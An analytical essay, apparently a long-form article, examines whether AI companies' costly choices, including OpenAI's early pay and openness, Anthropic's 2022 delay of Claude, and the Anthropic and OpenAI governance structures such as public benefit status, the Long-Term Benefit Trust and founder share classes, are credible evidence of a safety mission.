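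However, the emails have their own bias. The founders were often writing to a donor who feared that DeepMind would win, so they had reason to stress whatever would help OpenAI compete. Lawyers and the company also chose which messages to release. Some messages suggest that the founders were sincere. In November 2015, Altman planned to require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity, and to mention this rule in researchers' contracts. Brockman wrote "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" in his email about the moral high ground.

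The founders' motives were mixed again in September 2017, when they were negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They were risking their largest source of money, apparently on principle, and Musk ended the talks and threatened to stop funding them. But in the same letter they admitted that the prospect of a financial return had been driving their decisions. In private notes that month, which Fortune (2026) quotes from a court order, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would ruin both the founders' freedom to choose and "the economics". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* objects that Musk's side quoted the notes out of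 context.

The court did not settle what the founders had promised or meant. In May 2026, a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reported that the jurors answered only the questions about the deadline and that Musk said he would appeal.

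Sutskever's email is good evidence that OpenAI expected a private benefit from its openness. OpenAI also gave up little by being open in 2015, so a laboratory with purely commercial aims might well have done the same for a few years. Giving up shares was a larger sacrifice, but the founders could undo it, and did within four years.

### Who accepted lower pay

In February 2016 Brockman sent Musk a list of what competitors were paying or offering researchers. The list can be compared with OpenAI's own offers at the time, some of which included stock from Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman then ran. For two people, it can also be compared with the pay OpenAI later reported in its tax filing for 2016.

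| Researcher | Pay or offer elsewhere, per year | OpenAI's offer or pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | $6 million (Google) | More than $1.9 million in 2016 |
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million (Facebook, verbal offer) | $275,000 plus stock |
| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 (Facebook) | $300,000 including bonus |
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000 (Google) | More than $800,000 in 2016 |
| John Schulman | $250,000 to $300,000 (DeepMind) | $275,000 plus stock |

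The Google figure for Sutskever comes from his May 2026 testimony, which *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reported. He gave up about two-thirds of the salary he could have had. Schulman and Goodfellow gave up little or nothing, and Goodfellow earned more than $800,000 even though he only joined in March. When Brockman had asked whether to hold firm on pay, Musk told him to "go higher". Tulloch worried about the pay cut and stayed at Facebook.

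Money mattered even to those who joined. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers. He said the new recruits were in good spirits because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side, but he also proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. The next day OpenAI added $100,000 to each salary and asked for a personal promise to ignore other offers. Two years later Brockman wrote that OpenAI lost people "pretty much only on comp", meaning pay. The mission seems to have made researchers willing to consider OpenAI and to have reduced the pay it needed to offer them.

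Recruiting Sutskever may have been worth more to OpenAI than any saving on salaries. *Elon Musk says OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever should join xAI or Tesla* (Mollman, 2023) quotes Musk calling the hire "the linchpin for OpenAI being successful", although Musk was praising a recruit he had helped to win. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* (AI News, 2026) reports that Sutskever testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, and that Brockman acknowledged one of about $30 billion. Nobody could have counted on such sums in 2015, when Altman nearly didn't start OpenAI because Google seemed too far ahead, so Sutskever's decision to join still looked like a sacrifice when he made it.

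### What a mission is worth to other employers

OpenAI's offers are too few to show how much pay people generally give up for work they believe in. The economist Scott Stern studied a similar trade among biologists in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). He compared the job offers that each postdoctoral biologist had received before choosing a job. Comparing salaries across scientists would have been misleading, because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom to publish. Offers that allowed more open science came with lower salaries, and Stern estimated that being allowed to publish lowered the salary by about a quarter. The result held among non-academic employers, but it depended on comparing offers to the same scientist.

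Researchers who value publication for its own sake may accept less pay for it, which Stern called the preference effect. *Scientific workforce* (Williams, 2015) explains that publishing can also make a company's research more productive, for example by keeping its staff in touch with outside work. A company that benefits this way might be willing to pay its scientists more, which would hide part of the pay discount. OpenAI could have benefited from both effects. Publishing also builds a scientist's reputation, which helps in the next job, so accepting lower pay is not always a sacrifice for the scientist either.

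Stern's study is about openness. In 2016 Vanessa Burbano, a business strategy researcher, tested whether people also accept less pay to work for an employer that does good. In field experiments on two online labour markets, she hired freelancers for short jobs and told a random selection of them about the employer's socially responsible activities. On one of the sites, Elance, those who received the message asked for about 44% less for the same job. That percentage probably would not carry over to a researcher's salary, because a freelancer who cuts the price of a small job gives up very little money.

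In a study published in 2019, the economists Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List set up a real data-entry company and varied its job advertisements. Some advertisements described the work as socially beneficial, and the company offered either $11 or $15 an hour. The social message raised the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as the 36% higher wage did. It also attracted people who worked faster and made fewer mistakes. An employer may therefore gain from a mission even if it pays the full market wage.

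### Retention and the pay offers of 2025

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles, reported in 2025 that Anthropic still employed 80% of its hires after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. For DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly eleven to one.

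These figures fit the idea that Anthropic's mission attracts and keeps people, but DeepMind kept almost as many without making comparable sacrifices. Anthropic's growth also partly explains the one-sided moves. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) reports that the company had fewer than 200 employees in late 2023 and about 2,300 two years later. A company growing that fast hires from across the industry, and its larger competitors have more people to lose.

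Rising share values also keep people in their jobs, because employees usually earn their shares over several years and lose any they haven't yet earned if they leave. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September. Someone who refused a competitor's offer in between may have believed in the mission, expected the shares to rise, or both. Equity cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's value was also rising rapidly and it kept fewer people. OpenAI's leadership crisis in November 2023 may explain some of the difference. The figures also predate Anthropic's stock-market listing. If many employees leave once they can sell their shares, they were probably staying for the equity.

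During Meta's recruiting drive in the summer of 2025, researchers who stayed loyal to their employers had to turn down much more money than before. Altman said in June that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted so far. Within weeks, several well-known OpenAI researchers had moved to Meta. Amodei said that many at Anthropic had turned Meta down and that he would not match its offers to individuals, because this would be unfair to equally skilled colleagues. His co-founder Benjamin Mann attributed the refusals to Anthropic's mission, saying that the best outcome for these employees at Meta was to make money, whereas at Anthropic they could affect the future of humanity.

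Both men were advertising their company as a place to work, and a few of Anthropic's staff did leave for Meta. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded a few months earlier by former OpenAI staff, also refused enormous sums, although it had made no notable sacrifice for safety. One was Tulloch, the engineer OpenAI had failed to hire in 2016. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's offer to him could have been worth up to $1.5 billion over six years, though Meta called this description inaccurate. He refused the offer in the summer but joined Meta in October. So people turn down huge offers for many reasons, including loyalty to colleagues, ownership of a promising company and the hope of a better offer.

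The best test would follow people with offers of similar pay and equity from two companies that differed mainly in mission, as Stern did with biologists. No AI company has published such data. Researchers' own explanations of their choices are a poor substitute, for the reason Mowshowitz gave about job candidates.

### What the benefit is worth in money

Even without such data, a rough estimate shows how large the recruitment benefit could be. OpenAI had 55 employees in July 2017. If 40 of them had each accepted $300,000 a year less than they could have earned elsewhere, the company would have saved $12 million a year. One year's savings could have paid for enough processors to expand OpenAI's computing cluster from 600 to 5,000, which Sutskever said that July would cost at most $12 million.

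If a company had 2,300 employees, as Anthropic did in late 2025, and they could earn an average of $500,000 elsewhere, a 10% pay discount for the mission would save it $115 million a year. Stern's 25% discount would save nearly $290 million. Keeping 80% of staff for two years instead of 67% would also cut annual departures from 18.1% of staff to about 10.6%, or by roughly 175 people. If each departure costs $500,000 in recruitment and lost work, the company would save about $87 million a year, or $44 million if the mission explains only half of the difference in retention.

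These savings are modest for a company of that size. Kahn reports that Anthropic was on course to spend $2.8 billion more cash than it took in during 2025, and $115 million is about 4% of that. But the average understates the savings on the few researchers whom competitors value most. If ten of them each turned down an extra $25 million a year, they would save their employer $250 million, more than it would save from the 10% discount on the whole staff.

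A single sacrifice accounts for only the part of these savings that the company would lose without it. If a tenth of the mission's appeal came from one refused contract or delayed model, that decision would account for about $12 million of the $115 million saved each year. Recruitment savings alone could therefore cover the cost of an inexpensive promise like OpenAI's early openness, but they would rarely cover a decision that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

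### Believers inside the company

A company that recruits with a mission will employ people who believe in it, and they can make the mission hard to abandon. In January 2018 OpenAI was considering raising money by selling a digital currency to the public. Altman told Musk that members of the safety team had "a lot of concerns" and that getting the staff's agreement was important. OpenAI dropped the idea, but the staff's concerns may not have been the only reason, since Musk also opposed it and Brockman said the founders' own thinking had changed. When Amodei left three years later, several colleagues went with him, partly because they thought OpenAI put too much emphasis on commercial products.

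A founder who planned to drop the mission once it had served its purpose would have reason to avoid hiring such people, so recruiting them and giving them real influence is some evidence that the founder is sincere. But once they have joined, even a chief executive who is indifferent to the mission may try to stop them from leaving by making sacrifices to keep a promise. Their presence makes the company more likely to act on its mission, but it also makes each later sacrifice weaker evidence of what its leaders want.

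Employees do not always use this power for the mission. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Sutskever, who had helped to remove him, was worried about his honesty and about safety. Employees threatened to resign en masse, as Calcalist recounts, and Microsoft offered to hire them. More than 700 of about 770 signed a letter demanding that the board resign, and Altman was back within days. Many of them trusted Altman more than the board, but OpenAI was by then recruiting with equity as well as a mission, so they also had a financial reason to defend the company. They were about to sell shares in a deal that valued it at $86 billion, and the crisis put that deal at risk.

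## Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022

Anthropic had a working version of Claude months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Amodei has repeatedly cited the decision not to release it as a sacrifice for safety. One of the quarrels before Altman's dismissal was about a research report that praised Anthropic for holding Claude back.

According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and "decided to prioritize using it for safety research rather than public deployments". It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for *Time*, dates the decision to that summer, when the company had about 50 employees. He writes that Amodei knew a release could bring fame and fortune but worried about the consequences.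 In February 2026 Amodei said on a podcast that he had feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. He called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

Anthropic tested Claude with a few business partners over the winter and launched it on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. It did not open a public website for chatting with Claude until July. Fear of starting a race could explain why Anthropic held Claude back before ChatGPT appeared, but it hardly explains the delay afterward, when the race had begun. Anthropic may have waited a little longer to avoid advancing the frontier, if Claude was still better than ChatGPT, or it may not have been ready to launch.

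### Who can confirm the account

The chatbot almost certainly existed. In April 2022 Anthropic's researchers published a paper about a conversational assistant they had trained on human feedback. *The Atlantic* reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had rushed to release ChatGPT partly because they had heard that Anthropic was developing its own chatbot.

The reasons for the delay are harder to confirm, because accounts of them come almost entirely from Anthropic. The company published its explanation three months after ChatGPT became famous, when a developer that had simply been slow would also have had a motive to give a flattering explanation. Musk's lawsuit made OpenAI's early emails public, but there has been no similar disclosure of Anthropic's. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes joining the company around that time, but he wrote from memory and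 left out whatever his confidentiality agreements covered.

Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, offers some outside support for this account. Amodei gave him the impression that Anthropic had committed not to meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. The account is at least consistent with such a policy, under which Anthropic would have held back a chatbot better than anything on the market. However, Anthropic never made this a firm public commitment.

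### Four ways to pay for credibility

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), the report that caused trouble at OpenAI, appeared in October 2023. Written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), it examined how policymakers can judge the intentions of governments and companies that develop AI. It looked for costly signals, which it defined as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer a loss if it fails to keep its word.

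They described four mechanisms from the study of international relations. Scholars already knew two of them, tying hands and sunk costs, when Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added installment costs and reducible costs. The four differ in when the sender pays and in whether its later conduct changes the bill, as Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain:

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | AI example from Imbrie and colleagues |
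|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, the sender can recover some of the cost | Investment in more interpretable models |

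A developer that promises to test its models loses nothing unless someone catches it skipping a test. If it builds a testing facility, it has spent the money even if it later ignores the results. Quek's example of an installment cost is a military base abroad, which a government must keep paying to maintain. His example of a reducible cost is a bomb shelter, which is expensive to build but lowers a country's losses if it does go to war. An interpretable model, one whose inner workings people can inspect, could similarly benefit its developer by making faults easier to find.

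Quek also tested the mechanisms in experiments and found that each could make a signal more credible when its cost was high, and that reducible costs could do so even when they were low. This agrees with the biologists' finding that an honest signal need not be wasteful.

Imbrie and colleagues classed Anthropic's delay as an installment cost. By holding Claude back until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic gave up future revenue, a loss that in their view it could not offset later. They wrote that it did so to promote responsible norms in the industry, not to recoup the money through a larger market share.

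*Decoding Intentions* contrasted the delay with OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which described the model's risks and how OpenAI had tested it. Researchers received the card well, but according to the report, the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Competitors had rushed to catch up, and Google had created a fast track through its internal reviews.

CSET's classification depends on its judgement of Anthropic's motive. If the company expected its caution to attract customers later, some of the cost was reducible. Anthropic could also have limited the loss by releasing Claude at any time before ChatGPT appeared, after which it could no longer be first. The delay also doesn't fit CSET's definition of a costly signal very well, since Anthropic had made no public promise that it would have been penalised for breaking. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* does acknowledge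 that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

Patell and Guest give another reason to be careful with installment costs. They discuss whether the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A state bears an installment cost whatever it does later, so the cost does not change its later incentives, and an aggressive state would willingly bear it to appear harmless until it was strong enough to attack. Similarly, an AI company that meant to race as soon as it had the money could have accepted a few months' delay to look careful. But the delay could only make the company look careful to people who knew about it, and in 2022 very few did.

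### The quarrel on OpenAI's board

Helen Toner, one of the report's three authors, was also a director of OpenAI. A few weeks before the board dismissed Altman, he met her to discuss the report. The *New York Times* saw an email in which he complained to colleagues that the report seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's. According to Futurism, he reprimanded Toner and said the report had put OpenAI at risk during an investigation by the US Federal Trade Commission. Toner defended it as an academic paper.

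The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a *New Yorker* report that Altman then played directors off against one another to force Toner out. Willison (2023) quotes the writer Gwern, who considered Toner's paper a pretext. Gwern argued that removing her would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint directors who agreed with him. In a May 2024 interview covered by Fortune (2024), Toner accused Altman of repeated dishonesty. The dispute was therefore mostly about control of the board and whether its members could trust Altman. Still, if Altman's complaint about the paper was sincere, he believed that a few pages praising a competitor's caution could hurt OpenAI, which suggests that a reputation for caution was worth something by late 2023.

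After dismissing Altman, OpenAI's board offered Amodei the CEO job or a merger with Anthropic, and he declined both. Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, says Amodei could not have made a bigger sacrifice to signal his credibility. That probably overstates the sacrifice, since most of OpenAI's staff were soon threatening to leave and Amodei already ran a fast-growing company.

### What Anthropic lost and gained

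Anthropic's main loss may have been the chance to launch the first popular chatbot. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch. OpenAI's revenue was about $3.7 billion in 2024, while Dubach puts Anthropic's at $1 billion. If an earlier release had won Anthropic additional business equal to a tenth of OpenAI's, it would have added about $370 million to Anthropic's revenue that year.

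But releasing a chatbot first did not guarantee success. Character.AI, a start-up founded by former Google engineers, opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022, yet ChatGPT still came to dominate the market. Anthropic was much less well known than OpenAI and might have done no better than Character.AI.

The delay also spared Anthropic some risks. In November 2022 Meta withdrew the public demo of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because users had shown how easily it produced convincing nonsense. Google had a capable chatbot called LaMDA but gave the public only limited access, partly because it feared for its reputation. As a start-up, Anthropic had less reputation to protect, but it could have lost the trust of the researchers and officials it most wanted to impress if its launch had been embarrassing.

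Anthropic would also have struggled to serve a large audience. Even with Microsoft's data centres, OpenAI often had to turn ChatGPT users away in its first weeks because the service was at capacity. Anthropic could have served millions of free users only by diverting processors from research. Its access to computing power improved in early 2023, when Google, which had invested about $300 million, became its main cloud provider.

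The Claude that Anthropic eventually sold also differed from the Claude of summer 2022. In December 2022 the company's researchers described Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and Anthropic used it to train the Claude it released. Anthropic describes such safety techniques as often "pragmatically useful and economically valuable". The months it spent on safety research therefore also improved the product.

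### What it could have foreseen

When Anthropic made the decision, nobody knew how large the market for chatbots would be. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a "research preview" and built it on a model that its business customers were already using. Two weeks after the launch, when ChatGPT had more than a million users, Reuters reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect revenue of $200 million in 2023. Anthropic had even less reason to expect a fortune in summer 2022, before ChatGPT's launch.

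Suppose Anthropic's managers thought a release had a one-in-ten chance of earning the company an extra $500 million over the next few years, and otherwise nothing extra. The expected cost of waiting was $50 million. If avoiding blame, saving computing power and improving the product were worth $30 million, the delay was a net sacrifice of $20 million, but if they were worth $60 million, it was a sound business decision. These figures are invented, but outsiders know too little to rule out either case. The delay may well have turned out to be very expensive, as Amodei described it, even if he did not expect it to be.

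Anthropic also had enough money to wait. It had raised $124 million in 2021, and Louzon, a business blogger, recounts that it raised another $580 million in spring 2022 in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed that November, less than three weeks before ChatGPT appeared, and Anthropic could no longer count on its largest backer for more money. By the time it launched Claude, it had a commercial reason to do so in addition to its stated reason about the narrowing gap.

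Other developers' choices in 2022 give some idea of how a purely commercial company would have behaved. Google held its chatbot back, but it had a huge search business to protect. Character.AI, a closer match for Anthropic, released its product, although it had raised less money and needed users sooner. If 40% of purely commercial start-ups in Anthropic's position would have waited, compared with 80% of sincere ones, the likelihood ratio is 2, and an outsider who began at even odds should put the chance of sincerity at 67%. The delay is therefore modest evidence of a safety motive.

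In *Prisoner's dilemma* (2024), Amodei compares the decision to the game of that name, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. In these terms, Anthropic accepted the worst outcome for itself by holding back while its competitor went ahead. But the comparison assumes that Anthropic expected to profit from releasing Claude, which is in doubt. If *The Atlantic* is right, the delay did not prevent the race, because the rumour of Claude was enough to hurry OpenAI. That would be a flaw in the plan, but it would cast doubt on the motive only if Amodei should have expected word to get out.

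Reputation is the least likely motive for the original decision, because a company that wanted public credit for restraint in 2022 would have announced it, and Anthropic did not. Its silence is less useful for choosing between the other explanations. Anthropic might have kept quiet out of sincere concern that news of a powerful chatbot would encourage others to build one, or because its product was unfinished and it had nothing to announce.

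Anthropic could still have expected some credit in private. Vendrov recalls that a co-founder who was recruiting him said serious people in Washington were following AI closely and trusted the co-founder. Vendrov says he decided to join at that moment. He doesn't connect this trust with the delay, but his account shows that Anthropic could gain influence and recruits from a reputation that most of the public knew nothing about.

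Anthropic received public credit for the delay later, as it retold the story. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic*, began an account of the company's November 2026 share sale with the delay and wrote that the founders had told investors about one decision they were prepared to make again. The founders could hardly have planned in 2022 for the story to help sell shares four years later. But by 2026, when Anthropic held back Mythos for four months, they had good reason to expect people to notice the company's restraint.

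## Governance structures that put a mission above profit

Anthropic could have reversed its 2022 decision to hold Claude back at any time. A legal structure that gives outsiders power over the company is harder to undo, so creating one could be better evidence of the founders' motives. But founders can also use such a structure to strengthen their own control, and Anthropic's founders have both given power to outsiders and increased their own.

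### What the law asks of directors

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company must give the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, with legal liability for misleading statements. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Willison (2026) found that the company's 2021 charter instead gave the purpose as humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Almost any lawful AI business could claim to serve either purpose.

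Delaware law does not tell directors of a public benefit corporation how much weight to give shareholders' financial interests, the interests of others the company affects, and its stated public benefit. A court will normally uphold their decision if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something that no sensible person would approve. A board may therefore delay a dangerous model at shareholders' expense, but it may also consider the danger and release the model anyway. The board must report to shareholders at least every two years on how the company has promoted its public benefit, but the law does not require an outside audit of the report.

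Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a listed company, they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic (2026) sold its shares for $83 each that November, so $2 million bought about 24,100 of them. People harmed by a model cannot sue under this law, though they might have other grounds, such as negligence.

The directors of an ordinary company also have wide discretion, and could defend a delay as good for long-term profits. They have the least freedom when someone offers to buy the company. The law professor Stavros Gadinis explained to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that Twitter's directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's 2022 offer because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. The board of a public benefit corporation could have refused because it distrusted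 the buyer.

Being a public benefit corporation is weak evidence of a company's motives, because the status is easy to adopt and mostly allows directors to do good without requiring it. It is also easy to drop, since Delaware has required only an ordinary majority of shareholders' votes since 2020, unless a company's charter sets a higher threshold. Musk's AI company, xAI, was a public benefit corporation in Nevada until it gave up the status in 2024, CNBC later reported.

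### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic added two further layers of control, a trust and a special share for its founders.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
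| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (a single share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Elects and removes the Trust's directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic's success. It has five seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the filing. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit.

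Ortutay explains that the Trust elects three of Anthropic's seven directors by itself and the founders' majority decides another three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but cannot appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. The trustees can therefore count on choosing only three directors in a serious dispute, although news reports often state that the Trust elects four.

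The founders' share cannot be diluted by issuing new stock, and it stays in force until fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at Anthropic for 90 days. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes these rules. The Trust's share does not expire, so the Trust would gain influence as founders left. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the Trust to run Anthropic eventually.

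### Who can overrule the Trust

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that trustees have no authority over Anthropic's strategy or daily management. Under the company's safety policy, the chief executive and a senior safety officer make the final decision on whether a model's risks are acceptable. The risk report needs approval from both the Trust and the board only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI creates much of the danger anyway, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026).

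The seven founders can also abolish the Trust if they all agree and a majority of shareholders with voting rights supports them, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Any one founder can therefore block this, which protects the Trust from impatient investors. But if the founders united against the trustees, they would mainly need support from employees, who own a great deal of stock. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally during a dispute over, for example, whether to hold a model back for two months of extra tests.

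Employees would have a financial reason to oppose a delay. NPR puts the holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at about $232 billion, an average of nearly $44 million each. If a delay reduced the share price by 5%, the average employee would lose about $2.2 million on paper. Many joined because of the mission and might accept the loss, but OpenAI's staff forced their board to take Altman back in 2023 with less money at stake.

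The Class E shares give employees a formal role as well. Popular AI says they carry votes on specified protections in the structure, and Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that they would break ties on some corporate issues.

Ordinary shareholders can do much less to defend the Trust. Sharma reports that an outside investor or group can sue to enforce the trust agreement only after holding at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year, and must keep that stake until the case ends. Since Amazon, Google and other Class N holders own at least a third of the company, a tenth of the remaining shares would have cost roughly $90 billion at the offer price. Only a giant fund could therefore sue over a breach of the Trust's rules, though an investor with $2 million can sue the directors for ignoring the public benefit. The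 trustees, the company and the founders' company can each sue without meeting the 10% threshold.

### OpenAI after October 2025

OpenAI's non-profit has stronger powers on paper. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, with a 26% stake in the new public benefit corporation and the power to appoint and remove all its directors. The foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) traces these powers to an agreement with California's attorney general, who can object if OpenAI breaks it. No comparable agreement protects Anthropic's Trust.

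However, most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would often be supervising themselves. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for such people "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce the problem. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Altman, or someone designated in his place, still decides whether a model is safe enough to release unless the committee intervenes.

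OpenAI's structure is weaker evidence of its leaders' motives than Anthropic's is, because OpenAI's leaders had less choice. They had planned to end the non-profit's control but abandoned the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, makes a similar point in an interview for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). He says that OpenAI was constrained at every stage after it first chose to be a non-profit, whereas Anthropic could have had any structure it wanted. He also suspects that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen their agreement with the company if the agreement made it difficult to sell shares to the public.

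### What the structures cost

Investors in Anthropic gave up most of the control their money would normally buy. After the share sale, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, yet neither can vote on general matters. They may not have minded much, because British competition regulators had examined both companies' ties to Anthropic in 2024 and a large voting stake would have attracted more scrutiny. As Zinner notes, suppliers that invest in Anthropic also have contracts that govern when it can draw financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent, so they have some influence without votes.

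Investors who dislike the structure will probably pay less for the shares. A 1% discount would have reduced Anthropic's value at the offer price by about $14 billion. But nobody can observe what the same company would have been worth with an ordinary board. Anthropic raised a record sum, and its shares closed on their second day at $88.91, about 7% above the offer price. That rules out a general boycott by investors, but not a discount of 1% or even 10%.

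Before the filing, analysts at PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 and estimated that the prospectus could move the score to between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range for any item on their scorecard. The unknowns included founder control and the Trust's status. The score could fall by 2.5 points but rise by only 0.5, so the analysts seem to have considered governance more of a risk than a selling point.

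Other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller than Anthropic, and their share prices depend mostly on sales of glasses and insurance. The software company Veeva is a better comparison because it listed as an ordinary company in 2013 and became a public benefit corporation in 2021. Its shareholders approved the change overwhelmingly, so they probably didn't expect it to cost them much. The legal scholars Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon found in 2021 that venture capital firms were investing in privately held public benefit corporations in meaningful numbers, mostly at an early stage.

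Founder control seems to cost investors little at first. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on American technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The extra classes probably did not cause the difference, since founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand them. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that companies with unequal votes tend to be worth more than similar companies when they list, but that this premium fades and may become a discount after six years or more. The cost to Anthropic's investors may therefore come much later.

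The Trust can also cause delays. Fried says that needing the agreement of the Trust or its directors "can throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. If an argument with the trustees delayed a model by two weeks, and that model would have raised revenue by 5%, the company would lose about $130 million in sales. This would be a substantial sacrifice, but the company would make it only if the trustees objected to something.

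Fried worries more about rare but very expensive disputes. He and Idan Reiter compare Anthropic and OpenAI with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, the only other for-profit business they know of in which guardians of a mission could override investors. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board with power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board decided to stop its Israeli licensee from selling the ice cream. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, seven American states sold Unilever investments, and Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion over several months. Much of that fall may have had other causes, such as rising costs and Unilever's unpopular bid for a consumer health business. The board also failed to stop the sales, because Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream.

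### Which parts a commercial founder would want

The structure also has private benefits. It may reassure safety-minded recruits, as OpenAI's non-profit status once did, and customers who want a supplier with some outside supervision. The trustees' reputations could also help Anthropic with officials and large customers, even if the trustees never opposed its managers. The four trustees are Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank in Washington; Neil Shah, the chair, who leads a global health charity; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Mowshowitz describes the Trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and none of the four is known mainly for research on AI safety.

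The most direct benefit to Anthropic's founders is control. The seven hold about 240 million shares each and own roughly 10% of the company, but they cast 50.1% of the general vote. The justification given in the filing is that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). Founders seek the same power at companies that don't put a mission above profit. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* compares the arrangement to that of Palantir, a data analysis company whose founders kept control when it listed. Mark Zuckerberg also controls Meta through shares with extra votes.

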